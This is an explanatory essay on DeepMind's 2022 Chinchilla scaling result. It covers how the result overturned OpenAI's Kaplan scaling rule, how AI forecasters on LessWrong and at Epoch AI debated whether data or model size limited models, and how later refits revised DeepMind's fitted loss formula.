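# How AI Safety Forecasters Read the 2022 Chinchilla Scaling Result

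## The 2022 result and the rule it replaced

On 29 March 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the Chinchilla scaling result, a finding about how to train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better with the same amount of computation. They then built such a model, Chinchilla, which beat a DeepMind model four times its size.

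The finding mattered a good deal to people who were trying to forecast when very advanced AI would arrive. Many of them based their dates on computation, estimating how much a system of a given ability would need and when somebody could afford that much. A change in the best way to use computation affects nearly every step of such an estimate. Over the following months, forecasters argued about whether the world had enough text to train on, how much it would now cost to build a system of a given ability, how many copies of a model a company could run, and whether advanced AI would arrive sooner or later as a result.

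### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training repeatedly runs text through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

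Researchers score the predictions by their loss. They take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, drop the minus sign, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20 per cent would have a loss of 1.6. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never fully predictable.

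Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). It follows, near enough, from N and D. To process one token the network does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many again, another 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, accordingly put the cost of training at about 6N per token, so that for a whole training run

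C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate leaves out attention, an operation inside the network that typically adds less than a tenth for models of this kind.

A laboratory with GPT-3's compute budget of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP could train a model half the size of GPT-3 on 600 billion tokens, or one twice the size on 150 billion. A model that is too small can't make use of all that text, while one that is too large runs out of compute early in its training. Researchers call the split between model size and training data compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss, which happens somewhere between these extremes. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 both tried to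 find that split and how it changes as budgets grow.

### The Kaplan rule

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, most of them small, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along regular curves. With enough data and training, for instance, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Formulas that predict loss from parameters, tokens or compute are called scaling laws.

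Kaplan and colleagues concluded from these curves that "big models may be more important than big data," and derived a rule for allocating compute. The best model size grew as about C^0.73 and the number of tokens as about C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Larger models got more out of each token, so they reasoned that it was better to build a very large model and stop training long before it had finished improving.

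"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recognized that its rule would fail at some scale. Data grew so slowly under the rule that the predicted loss would eventually drop below what another of the paper's formulas allowed for that amount of data. The paper put this point at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and in January 2020 described it as still "many orders of magnitude away". GPT-3 appeared four months later and used about a third of that compute.

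Brown and colleagues say they relied on this analysis when they chose to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. They compare a GPT-3 model of roughly 3 billion parameters with the earlier RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million. The two took about the same compute to train, but RoBERTa-Large trained on 2 trillion tokens and the GPT-3 model on 300 billion. All eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens. OpenAI had more text available, since its filtered web pages alone held 410 billion tokens and training used less than half of them.

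Other developers then built bigger models but trained them on roughly as much data as OpenAI had used. NVIDIA's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* describes the extreme case, a model three times the size of GPT-3 trained on 270 billion of the 339 billion tokens prepared for it. The table below lists the figures Hoffmann and colleagues collected for the largest models of the standard type, with the ratio calculated in the last column.

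| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
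| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### DeepMind's experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues went back to the same question with larger models and more varied runs. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million parameters to 16 billion, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and they estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time, and noted for every level of compute which run had the lowest loss.
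- They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes on each budget, and plotted loss against size, which gave a valley for every budget with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the best split from it.

The formula in the third method was

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

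The first number is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and shrinks as N grows, and the third is the penalty for having finite data and shrinks as D grows. The two exponents are close, so extra compute does most good when it brings down both penalties together. (The constants are less solid than they look: Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a later attempt at replication, describes this version of the formula as poorly fit.)

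The three methods agreed fairly well. The best model size grew as C^0.50 by the first, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the third, and the exponent for training tokens was one minus the exponent for model size. The model-size exponents are all far below Kaplan's 0.73, and they amount to the rule that whenever the model doubles in size, the training text should double too. The second method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

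DeepMind estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on about 205 billion, and one with 67 billion on about 1.5 trillion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these figures. By the same estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have had 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and over 200 times the compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher, its largest model.

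All of this was extrapolated from models of at most 16 billion parameters, so Hoffmann and colleagues tested it, first at a small scale. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gave a best size of about 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's rule gave about 2.9 billion. The researchers trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

The large test used Gopher's budget, which DeepMind put at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The new estimates said that the best model for that money had between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind took the top of the range: Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. (The short formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, which is equal only roughly, but DeepMind's fuller count treats the two as the same.)

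Chinchilla outscored Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent, against 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and the benchmark's makers estimated that human experts would score about 90. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects, tied in two and lost in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of more varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. The paper also compares Chinchilla's MMLU score with predictions made in 2021 by 73 competitive forecasters. On average, they expected the best score by any model to be 57.1 per cent by June 2022 and 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 figure fifteen months early.

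Most of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher probably came from the better split of compute between model size and training data, but the two models differed in other ways. Chinchilla was trained with a newer algorithm (AdamW instead of Adam) and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. DeepMind found that these changes alone improved a 680-million-parameter model. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which may have included more of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this concern, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of plain text prediction. They also acknowledged that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at large scale and that they had none at intermediate scales.

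### Why the two papers disagreed

Two competent groups had asked nearly the same question and got very different answers. DeepMind attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually start a run with a brief warm-up, then lower the rate gradually to near zero. The model gains a good part of its final quality as the rate falls, so the decline has to match the length of the run. When DeepMind planned the decline for a run more than 25 per cent longer than the real one, the results were clearly worse.

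Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. To find out how well a model would do on 10 billion tokens, they could read the loss off partway through a run. But the learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been at the end of a run planned for 10 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than data. If short runs look worse than they should, models trained on small compute budgets seem to need more text than they do, and the increase in text needed as budgets grow looks smaller than it is. The extra compute then seems better used on a larger model.

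DeepMind also cited model size as a reason its result differed from Kaplan's. Most of its models had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had under 100 million, and a line fitted to small models has a somewhat different slope from one fitted to larger models.

In the spring of 2022 nearly everyone who wrote about the paper repeated the learning-rate explanation. That explanation was mostly wrong, although the rule held up. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its peculiarities one at a time. Matching the decline of the learning rate to each run only moved the exponent for model size from about 0.60 to 0.57. The rest of the gap came from Kaplan's failure to count the compute in the network's last layer, a warm-up phase that was too long for small models,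 and training settings that did not suit them. With everything corrected, the exponent was 0.50. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to the combination of small models and Kaplan's omission of the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers. They also reaffirmed DeepMind's exponents.

### A hundredfold increase in compute

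The two rules give fairly similar results for one step up in compute, but they diverge quickly over several. Training a model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens requires 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If that budget grows 100-fold, the Kaplan rule increases the model size by 100^0.73, or about 29 times, and the amount of training text by 100^0.27, or about 3.5 times. The Chinchilla rule increases both 10 times. A second 100-fold increase would multiply model size and training text by the same factors again.

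| Training compute | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
| 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 290 billion parameters, 690 billion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.3 trillion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |

The common starting point is a simplification, since the two rules also give different best splits at any one budget. In the last row, the Chinchilla model is about eight times smaller and needs about eight times as much text. Most of what forecasters went on to argue about follows from these two differences. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but 20 trillion tokens was far more than any developer had used by 2022.

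Switching to the Chinchilla rule also saves more compute at larger scales. Near the sizes that Kaplan tested, the two rules are similarly efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the gain is less than tenfold in compute over much of the range in current use, assuming developers had been following the Kaplan rule before. That is a large saving for one change in a training recipe, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in forecasts of advanced AI, which spanned many factors of ten.

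### The forecasters and their first reactions

The people who argued over the result were a fairly small, connected group. Many wrote on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, or on its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. Some worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded a lot of AI safety research. Ajeya Cotra developed her 2020 forecasting model, Bio Anchors, there. The model starts from estimates of how much computation the human brain does.

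The third centre, Epoch AI, began work in April 2022, within weeks of the DeepMind paper. *Announcing Epoch* lists a founding team of seven, including Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and Pablo Villalobos, and sets out a plan to study trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. By the time of its impact report for 2022, Epoch had 13 staff and a grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. The three groups had overlapping funding and interests, and they read each other's work.

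The news reached the forum in a link post by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger on language models. The post contained the paper's abstract, with some emphasis added, and one line of comment saying there were presumably implications for Bio Anchors. Commenters began working out those implications at once and disagreed about their direction. One reader wondered whether DeepMind could keep training Gopher on more text. Another answered that Gopher had received only about 6 per cent of the right amount of compute for its size, and that with the compute needed to finish training it, DeepMind could train nearly three optimal models of 175 billion parameters from scratch.

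Matthew Barnett, who wrote regularly on AI forecasting, summarised the paper on Twitter on 31 March. He concluded that the period in which companies benefited from pushing parameter counts rapidly beyond about 500 billion was ending, and that the era of scaling up datasets "has just begun".

Another pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, wrote the fullest early account for this audience, an explainer covering the Kaplan rule, the valleys in DeepMind's second method and the role of the learning rate. It began by explaining that training a model of 1 million parameters on ten books takes about as much computation as training one of 10 million parameters on one book. 1a3orn concluded that a service built on a language model should cost at most a third as much to run at the same quality. 1a3orn also concluded that there should be no larger language models for at least a few years, because a model of 520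 billion parameters would make sense only with about 60 times Gopher's compute.

The prediction of no larger models failed almost immediately, though narrowly. Google released PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion tokens, and it outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks. In DeepMind's 12 April summary, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) noted that PaLM had used about five times Chinchilla's compute, and that their method did predict a win for such a model despite its poor split of compute between parameters and data. They estimated that Google could have used the same compute to train a better model, with 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. 1a3orn had described what a developer following the new rule should do, but a developer with enough compute could ignore the rule and still train a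 stronger model than Chinchilla.

About a week after the DeepMind paper, a LessWrong essay, *Is the scaling race finally on*, called it a "bombshell". Its writer had expected a phase of massive scaling a year earlier, but had then watched laboratories replicate GPT-3 without going far beyond it. The writer now thought this pause made sense, because OpenAI had perhaps noticed that its own scaling laws were off. Better performance for the same compute, cheaper deployment and easier engineering would all make heavy spending on language models more tempting. The writer did not expect finding trillions of tokens to be a problem in the medium term. 1a3orn was not very worried either, and thought that gathering more good data would be far easier than spreading ever larger models over thousands of machines.

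## Whether model size or data was holding models back

In July 2022 nostalgebraist, whose link post had brought the DeepMind paper to LessWrong, published a long essay about it, *chinchilla's wild implications*. By then most readers accepted DeepMind's finding. nostalgebraist calculated how much limited model size and limited data were each reducing performance, and concluded that data was the "currently active constraint". The essay argued that more text would bring immense gains and more parameters almost none, so most of the landmark models of the previous two years were wastefully big.

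### When an input is binding

An input is the binding constraint on a model if increasing it would lower the loss more than increasing the other input by the same proportion. This comparison is fair because doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the training compute. If both doublings would help equally, neither input is the binding constraint and the model is roughly compute-optimal. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact condition that, at the best split, 1 per cent more parameters and 1 per cent more data have the same effect on the loss.

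An input can hold a model back even if another input costs more or will run out sooner. DeepMind drew the text for both Gopher and Chinchilla from one collection, MassiveText. Hoffmann and colleagues list how many times Chinchilla's training run went through each part of it, and those figures imply a total of about 2.3 trillion tokens. Gopher was trained on 300 billion, so if nostalgebraist was right, data was holding Gopher back while about seven-eighths of DeepMind's text went unused.

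### The two penalties

nostalgebraist started from the formula that DeepMind had fitted in its third method:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the same for every model, so differences in loss come only from the size penalty and the data penalty. Gopher's 280 billion parameters, raised to the power 0.34, come to about 7,800, and 406.4 divided by 7,800 gives a size penalty of 0.052. Its 300 billion tokens, raised to the power 0.28, come to about 1,635, which gives a data penalty of 0.251. Nearly five-sixths of Gopher's avoidable loss therefore came from training on too little text. Chinchilla has a larger size penalty, 0.083, but its data penalty is only 0.163, so its total loss is 0.057 lower for about the same compute.

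The table applies the formula to the main models of the period. The last two columns show how much the predicted loss would fall if a developer doubled one input and kept the other fixed.

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss | Gain from doubling parameters | Gain from doubling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
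| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 | 0.009 | 0.046 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| PaLM | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.924 | 0.009 | 0.034 |

By this measure, data limited every model in the table more than size did. For Gopher, doubling the text would have reduced the loss four times as much as doubling the parameters. nostalgebraist wrote that "Gopher's parameter count might as well be infinity", since no increase in size could cut the loss by more than 0.052. Data was the tighter limit even for Chinchilla, because DeepMind gave it 70 billion parameters and the fitted formula puts the best size for that budget at 40 billion.

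The predicted drop in loss from Gopher to Chinchilla, 2.9 per cent, was close to the 3.5 per cent that Hoffmann and colleagues measured on a standard sample of web pages. On a collection of old books the drop was 16 per cent, though some of those books may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had also fitted a formula for loss in terms of parameters and data, though it didn't measure quite the same thing as DeepMind's because it allowed for repeated passes over the text. With GPT-3's numbers in it, adding 10 per cent more parameters would have lowered the loss by almost the same amount as adding 10 per cent more text. So the case that data, rather than model size, was holding models back rested on DeepMind's measurements, and anyone using OpenAI's formula at the time would have had little reason to suspect it.

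### No model trained on Gopher's data, however large

nostalgebraist's strongest claim follows from the formula in one step. As the number of parameters grows without limit, the size penalty shrinks to zero but the data penalty stays where it is. A model of unlimited size that saw 300 billion tokens would therefore have a loss of

1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941.

Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.936, which no model trained on as much text as Gopher could match, however many parameters it had. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG were trained on no more text than Gopher, so that line of research could never have caught up by building bigger models.

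The margin behind nostalgebraist's claim is only 0.005, or about a quarter of one per cent of the loss. By the formula, a model of unlimited size would need about 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, and Gopher was trained on 300 billion. The formula isn't accurate enough to support such a fine distinction. Videau and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to DeepMind's original measurements, leaving out the largest models, and found that its predictions for those models were off by 1.2 per cent on average. Those models had 16 billion parameters, while nostalgebraist's claim is about a model with infinitely many.

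The claim also fails under the constants that Epoch AI later fitted to DeepMind's runs, which Schaipp (2026) reproduces in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*. With those constants, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would match Chinchilla. Data is still the main limit on Gopher under either set of constants, however, and catching up through size alone would take far more compute than Chinchilla used. The 2.2-trillion-parameter model would need about seven times as much. Under the original constants, even a model trained on 400 billion tokens would need 11 trillion parameters and about 45 times Chinchilla's compute to match it.

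"Gopher's data" also has to mean 300 billion tokens, each used once in training. Like DeepMind, nostalgebraist assumed that a model never trains on the same text twice. That was nearly true of the runs behind the formula, though Chinchilla itself went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that training again on the same text, or on paraphrases of it, brings the loss below what the single-pass formula gives for that amount of fresh text, though the gain has a limit. A developer restricted to Gopher's 300 billion tokens could therefore have repeated or paraphrased the text, as well as building a larger model.

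### The case of PaLM

PaLM looked like a counterexample, since it had beaten Chinchilla with nearly eight times the parameters but little more than half the text. nostalgebraist replied that its size was a minor part of the explanation. (The essay uses Google's figure of 780 billion training tokens; DeepMind's summary had given 768 billion.)

From Gopher to PaLM, the size penalty falls from 0.052 to 0.042 and the data penalty from 0.251 to 0.192. Data accounts for 0.059 of the total improvement of 0.069, or 85 per cent. Megatron-Turing NLG shows the same pattern. It was almost exactly PaLM's size but was trained on about a third as much text, and its predicted loss is barely better than Gopher's.

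The 85 per cent figure depends on using Gopher as the baseline, though. Compared with Chinchilla, PaLM's data penalty is 0.029 higher and its size penalty is 0.042 lower, so its whole advantage comes from its size. Both calculations are correct. Google did get a better model by adding parameters, but adding training text would have improved it more.

nostalgebraist worked out how much better. The formula's best use of PaLM's compute is a model with 63 billion parameters and 6.7 trillion tokens, slightly smaller than Chinchilla and with almost five times as much text. Its size penalty would be 0.087 and its data penalty 0.105, for a predicted loss of 1.882. That is 0.042 below PaLM, as much as Google could have gained by giving PaLM infinitely many parameters.

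For the same compute, DeepMind had suggested 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, based on a different fitting method. The formula gives that split a loss of 1.888, only 0.006 worse than its best split, because loss changes slowly near there. But the formula's best split needs far more text, at 6.7 trillion tokens, which was about twice nostalgebraist's rough estimate of what was available.

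Meta later trained a model much like the one nostalgebraist had described. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the amount DeepMind's rule suggests. For a model like this, DeepMind's formula makes the two penalties almost equal, at 0.083 and 0.084, and doubling the parameters would help slightly more than doubling the text. This estimate is rough, because Llama 3 used different text and split it into tokens differently. Still, within two years of the essay, data was probably no longer the main limit on at least one leading model of Chinchilla's size.

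### What a small difference in loss is worth

Calling a penalty of 0.052 tiny assumes that a small change in loss means a small change in what a model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict or don't depend on anything interesting. Suppose one token in a hundred requires some skill, such as carrying a digit in a sum, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The average loss falls by only 0.039. A model could therefore gain a new ability from a drop in loss smaller than Gopher's size penalty.

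The benchmark results also show that ability follows predicted loss only loosely. From GPT-3 to Gopher, the formula predicts a drop in loss of just 0.009, but the score on MMLU, the exam benchmark, rose by 16 points. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the predicted drop is six times larger, but the score rose by less than half as much. OpenAI and DeepMind used different training text, a factor the formula does not include, and this could account for much of Gopher's lead over GPT-3. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained on the same collection of text, but the gains still varied widely between benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues found an improvement of 14 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and none on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

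This objection weakens the remark that Gopher's size might as well be infinite more than it weakens the claim that data was the binding constraint. If important abilities can depend on the 0.052 of loss attributed to limited model size, they can also depend on the 0.251 attributed to limited data, which is nearly five times as large. Reversing the conclusion would require evidence that parameters are particularly useful for the abilities that matter, and that the loss gives those abilities too little weight.

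Veedrac, a LessWrong commenter, had suggested something like this in the discussion of 1a3orn's explainer. Veedrac had already put Chinchilla's numbers into the formula and found that extra parameters alone could remove only about a third of its avoidable loss. But Veedrac thought that while reaching the lowest possible loss might require more text, because there are many facts and turns of phrase to get right, general intelligence might not. In that case, OpenAI's approach of mostly adding parameters could still work, but it would be more expensive.

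DeepMind's results offer weak evidence that model size helps with reasoning and training text helps with knowledge. The four MMLU subjects in which Gopher beat the smaller Chinchilla were formal logic, college mathematics, econometrics and moral scenarios. On BIG-bench, Gopher's few wins included mathematical induction and logical arguments. But Chinchilla was ahead by 8 points in high-school mathematics and by 6 in abstract algebra, and many of these scores were close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. With only one pair of models and such small differences, the pattern could easily be chance.

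### Whether larger models learn more from each token

Veedrac also pointed out that large undertrained models still learn faster. DeepMind's formula is consistent with this in one sense, since a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss. By the formula, a model of Gopher's size would match Chinchilla after about 750 billion tokens, where Chinchilla needed 1.4 trillion. Training it would take about twice the compute, so a developer willing to use more compute can make up for having less text by adding parameters.

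The stronger version is that each additional token improves a larger model more than a smaller one. DeepMind's formula rules this out by construction, because it adds the two penalties and the data penalty doesn't depend on the number of parameters. To justify this, Hoffmann and colleagues treated the data penalty as the error left when training stops early. Theory suggests that, for common training algorithms, this error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The separation is still an assumption, and nostalgebraist's decomposition depends on it, because if size and data interact, one can't say that exactly 85 per cent of an improvement came from one of them.

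Videau and colleagues tested the assumption in 2026 with a formula that has one extra constant, k:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k.

When k is 1, this is DeepMind's formula. When k is below 1, adding parameters lowers the loss more if the model has more training text, and vice versa. For example, if k is one half and both terms inside the brackets equal 1, removing the size term lowers the loss by 0.41. If extra text first cuts the data term to a quarter, removing the size term lowers the loss by 0.62.

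On two large sets of training runs, Videau and colleagues found values of k between 0.31 and 0.45, well away from 1. The additive formula was accurate when size and data were in balance but was off by up to several per cent when they were far out of balance, as they were for GPT-3 and Gopher. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports that the effects of size and data do not appear fully separable. On DeepMind's original measurements the interaction was much weaker, with k at about 0.77, and the extra constant hardly improved the predictions. DeepMind's training settings may be part of the reason, since poorly tuned runs can hide an interaction.

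Veedrac was therefore probably right that larger models get more from each extra token. That doesn't support training larger models on 300 billion tokens, because the same interaction means that extra parameters help less when text is scarce. The data still sets a floor on loss that no increase in model size can get below, though the interaction changes how high that floor is. The interaction does, however, make nostalgebraist's accounting less precise.

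To tell whether size or data was holding models back, developers have to train some models with deliberately unbalanced ratios of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that if every model has the same number of tokens per parameter, researchers cannot tell from the results whether a given loss is due to size, data or their interaction. A developer who always followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore could not learn from its own runs whether the rule was right.

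### More machines or more time

Doubling the number of parameters (N) takes as many operations as doubling the amount of training text (D), but the extra work is organised differently. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of text. A developer can divide the work within each of these steps among many machines, but the steps have to happen one after another. Extra parameters make each step bigger, which a developer can handle by using more machines, though the machines then have to exchange more data. Extra text requires either more steps, which take more time, or larger batches.

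Gopher and Chinchilla both have 80 layers, the stages that text passes through in sequence, and Gopher is larger because its layers are twice as wide. Gopher's batches grew from 3 million tokens to 6 million during training, and Chinchilla's from 1.5 million to 3 million. Chinchilla trained on nearly five times as much text in batches half as large, so it needed about nine times as many steps, over 600,000 against roughly 70,000. Each step took about an eighth of the computation, so the total was nearly the same. But on this argument, a company that wanted to use ten times as many machines and finish in the same number of weeks would have found it easier to build a wider Gopher than to train Chinchilla for longer. 1a3orn had expected the larger model to be harder to engineer.

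How much this matters depends on how large batches can get before they waste compute. Beyond the critical batch size, a larger batch no longer cuts the number of training steps in proportion. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports that this limit grew when the researchers added data and kept the model the same, but hardly changed when they enlarged the model and kept the data the same. A developer with more text can therefore use larger batches, and so more machines, without losing efficiency. If the limit depended on model size instead, small models with a lot of text would face very long training runs.

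Schaipp's 2026 analysis of a large set of training runs points the same way. The best batch size grew as about D^0.57, where D is the number of training tokens, so the number of steps grows only as about D^0.43. At that rate, training on 22 times as much text as Gopher would take fewer than four times as many steps. The runs analyzed were far smaller than PaLM, so applying the relation at PaLM's scale is a guess. But if it held, nostalgebraist's alternative to PaLM, with 63 billion parameters and 6.7 trillion tokens, would have used batches of about 12 million tokens and finished in some 550,000 steps, fewer than DeepMind took to train Chinchilla.

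## How far the fitted formula could be trusted

nostalgebraist applied DeepMind's formula to models that nobody had trained, including one with unlimited parameters, and that asks far more of it than DeepMind's practical advice did. Chinchilla's win over Gopher is direct evidence that the large models of 2020 and 2021 were undertrained, and it needs no formula. It is a longer step to say that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion at every budget. It is longer still to trust the formula's losses for models many times larger than any that DeepMind had used to fit it. In 2024 researchers found that DeepMind had fitted the formula badly. The case for undertraining survived almost untouched, but many of the numbers that forecasters had calculated from the formula changed.

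### A replication from a picture

The DeepMind paper contains a plot with one dot for each training run. A dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the loss. In April 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You of Epoch AI converted the plot into a format that stores each dot's coordinates and colour, then used the colour scale to convert the colours into losses. The scale has only 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. The recovered model sizes also have some error because their axis has no tick marks.

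They recovered 245 runs, set aside five with strangely high losses, and fitted DeepMind's formula to the other 240:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The two exponents are nearly equal, so the best model size grows as C^0.51, where C is training compute. Some of the constants are still uncertain. For example, the coefficient on the data term is estimated at 2085, with a standard error of 1293.

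Epoch AI found two problems with the original, one of which was rounding. DeepMind printed the exponent for data as 0.28, but comments in the paper's source file give it as 0.2849. The formula raises numbers like 100 billion to that power, so the rounding makes the data penalty about 13 per cent too high, which explains most of the poor fit.

The unrounded constants were not the best fit either. A fitting program adjusts the constants until the error stops falling. DeepMind averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this after Epoch AI published its analysis.

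The 2022 paper contained warning signs. DeepMind gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that Epoch AI estimated it would take about 600,000 training runs to obtain. The formula also implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. With the new constants, all three methods agree.

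Epoch AI listed work that had relied on the faulty constants, including nostalgebraist's essay, several academic papers and three of its own analyses. One of those analyses put an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

### Gopher's data again

nostalgebraist had claimed that no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large. With Epoch AI's constants, an unlimited model on that text would reach a loss of

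1.817 + 0.132 = 1.949,

and Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, so the claim fails. It fails even with DeepMind's own constants once the missing digits are restored, by 1.914 to 1.921. The tiny margin that had supported it came from rounding. With the unrounded constants a model would still need over 100 trillion parameters to catch up, so the claim was nearly true in practice.

Further refits of the same runs change the constants again. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, used 217 of the recovered runs to check their fitting software. The table compares the sets of constants, and its last column shows the ratio that would give the lowest loss for Chinchilla's compute under each set.

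| Constants | Irreducible loss | Unlimited model on 300 billion tokens | Chinchilla | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 1.69 | 1.941 | 1.936 | 93 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.914 | 1.921 | 59 |
| Epoch AI | 1.82 | 1.949 | 1.974 | 18 |
| Epoch AI, with the five outliers | 1.89 | 1.971 | 2.015 | 6 |
| Czech and colleagues | 1.91 | 1.982 | 2.023 | 6 |

Restoring the five excluded runs, out of 245, lowers the best ratio of training tokens to parameters from 18 to 6. (Epoch AI's appendix gives 25.6 for the fit with the outliers, but the constants printed there imply about 6 at this budget.) Even so, if 6 were right, a developer who used 20 would waste only about an eighth of the compute.

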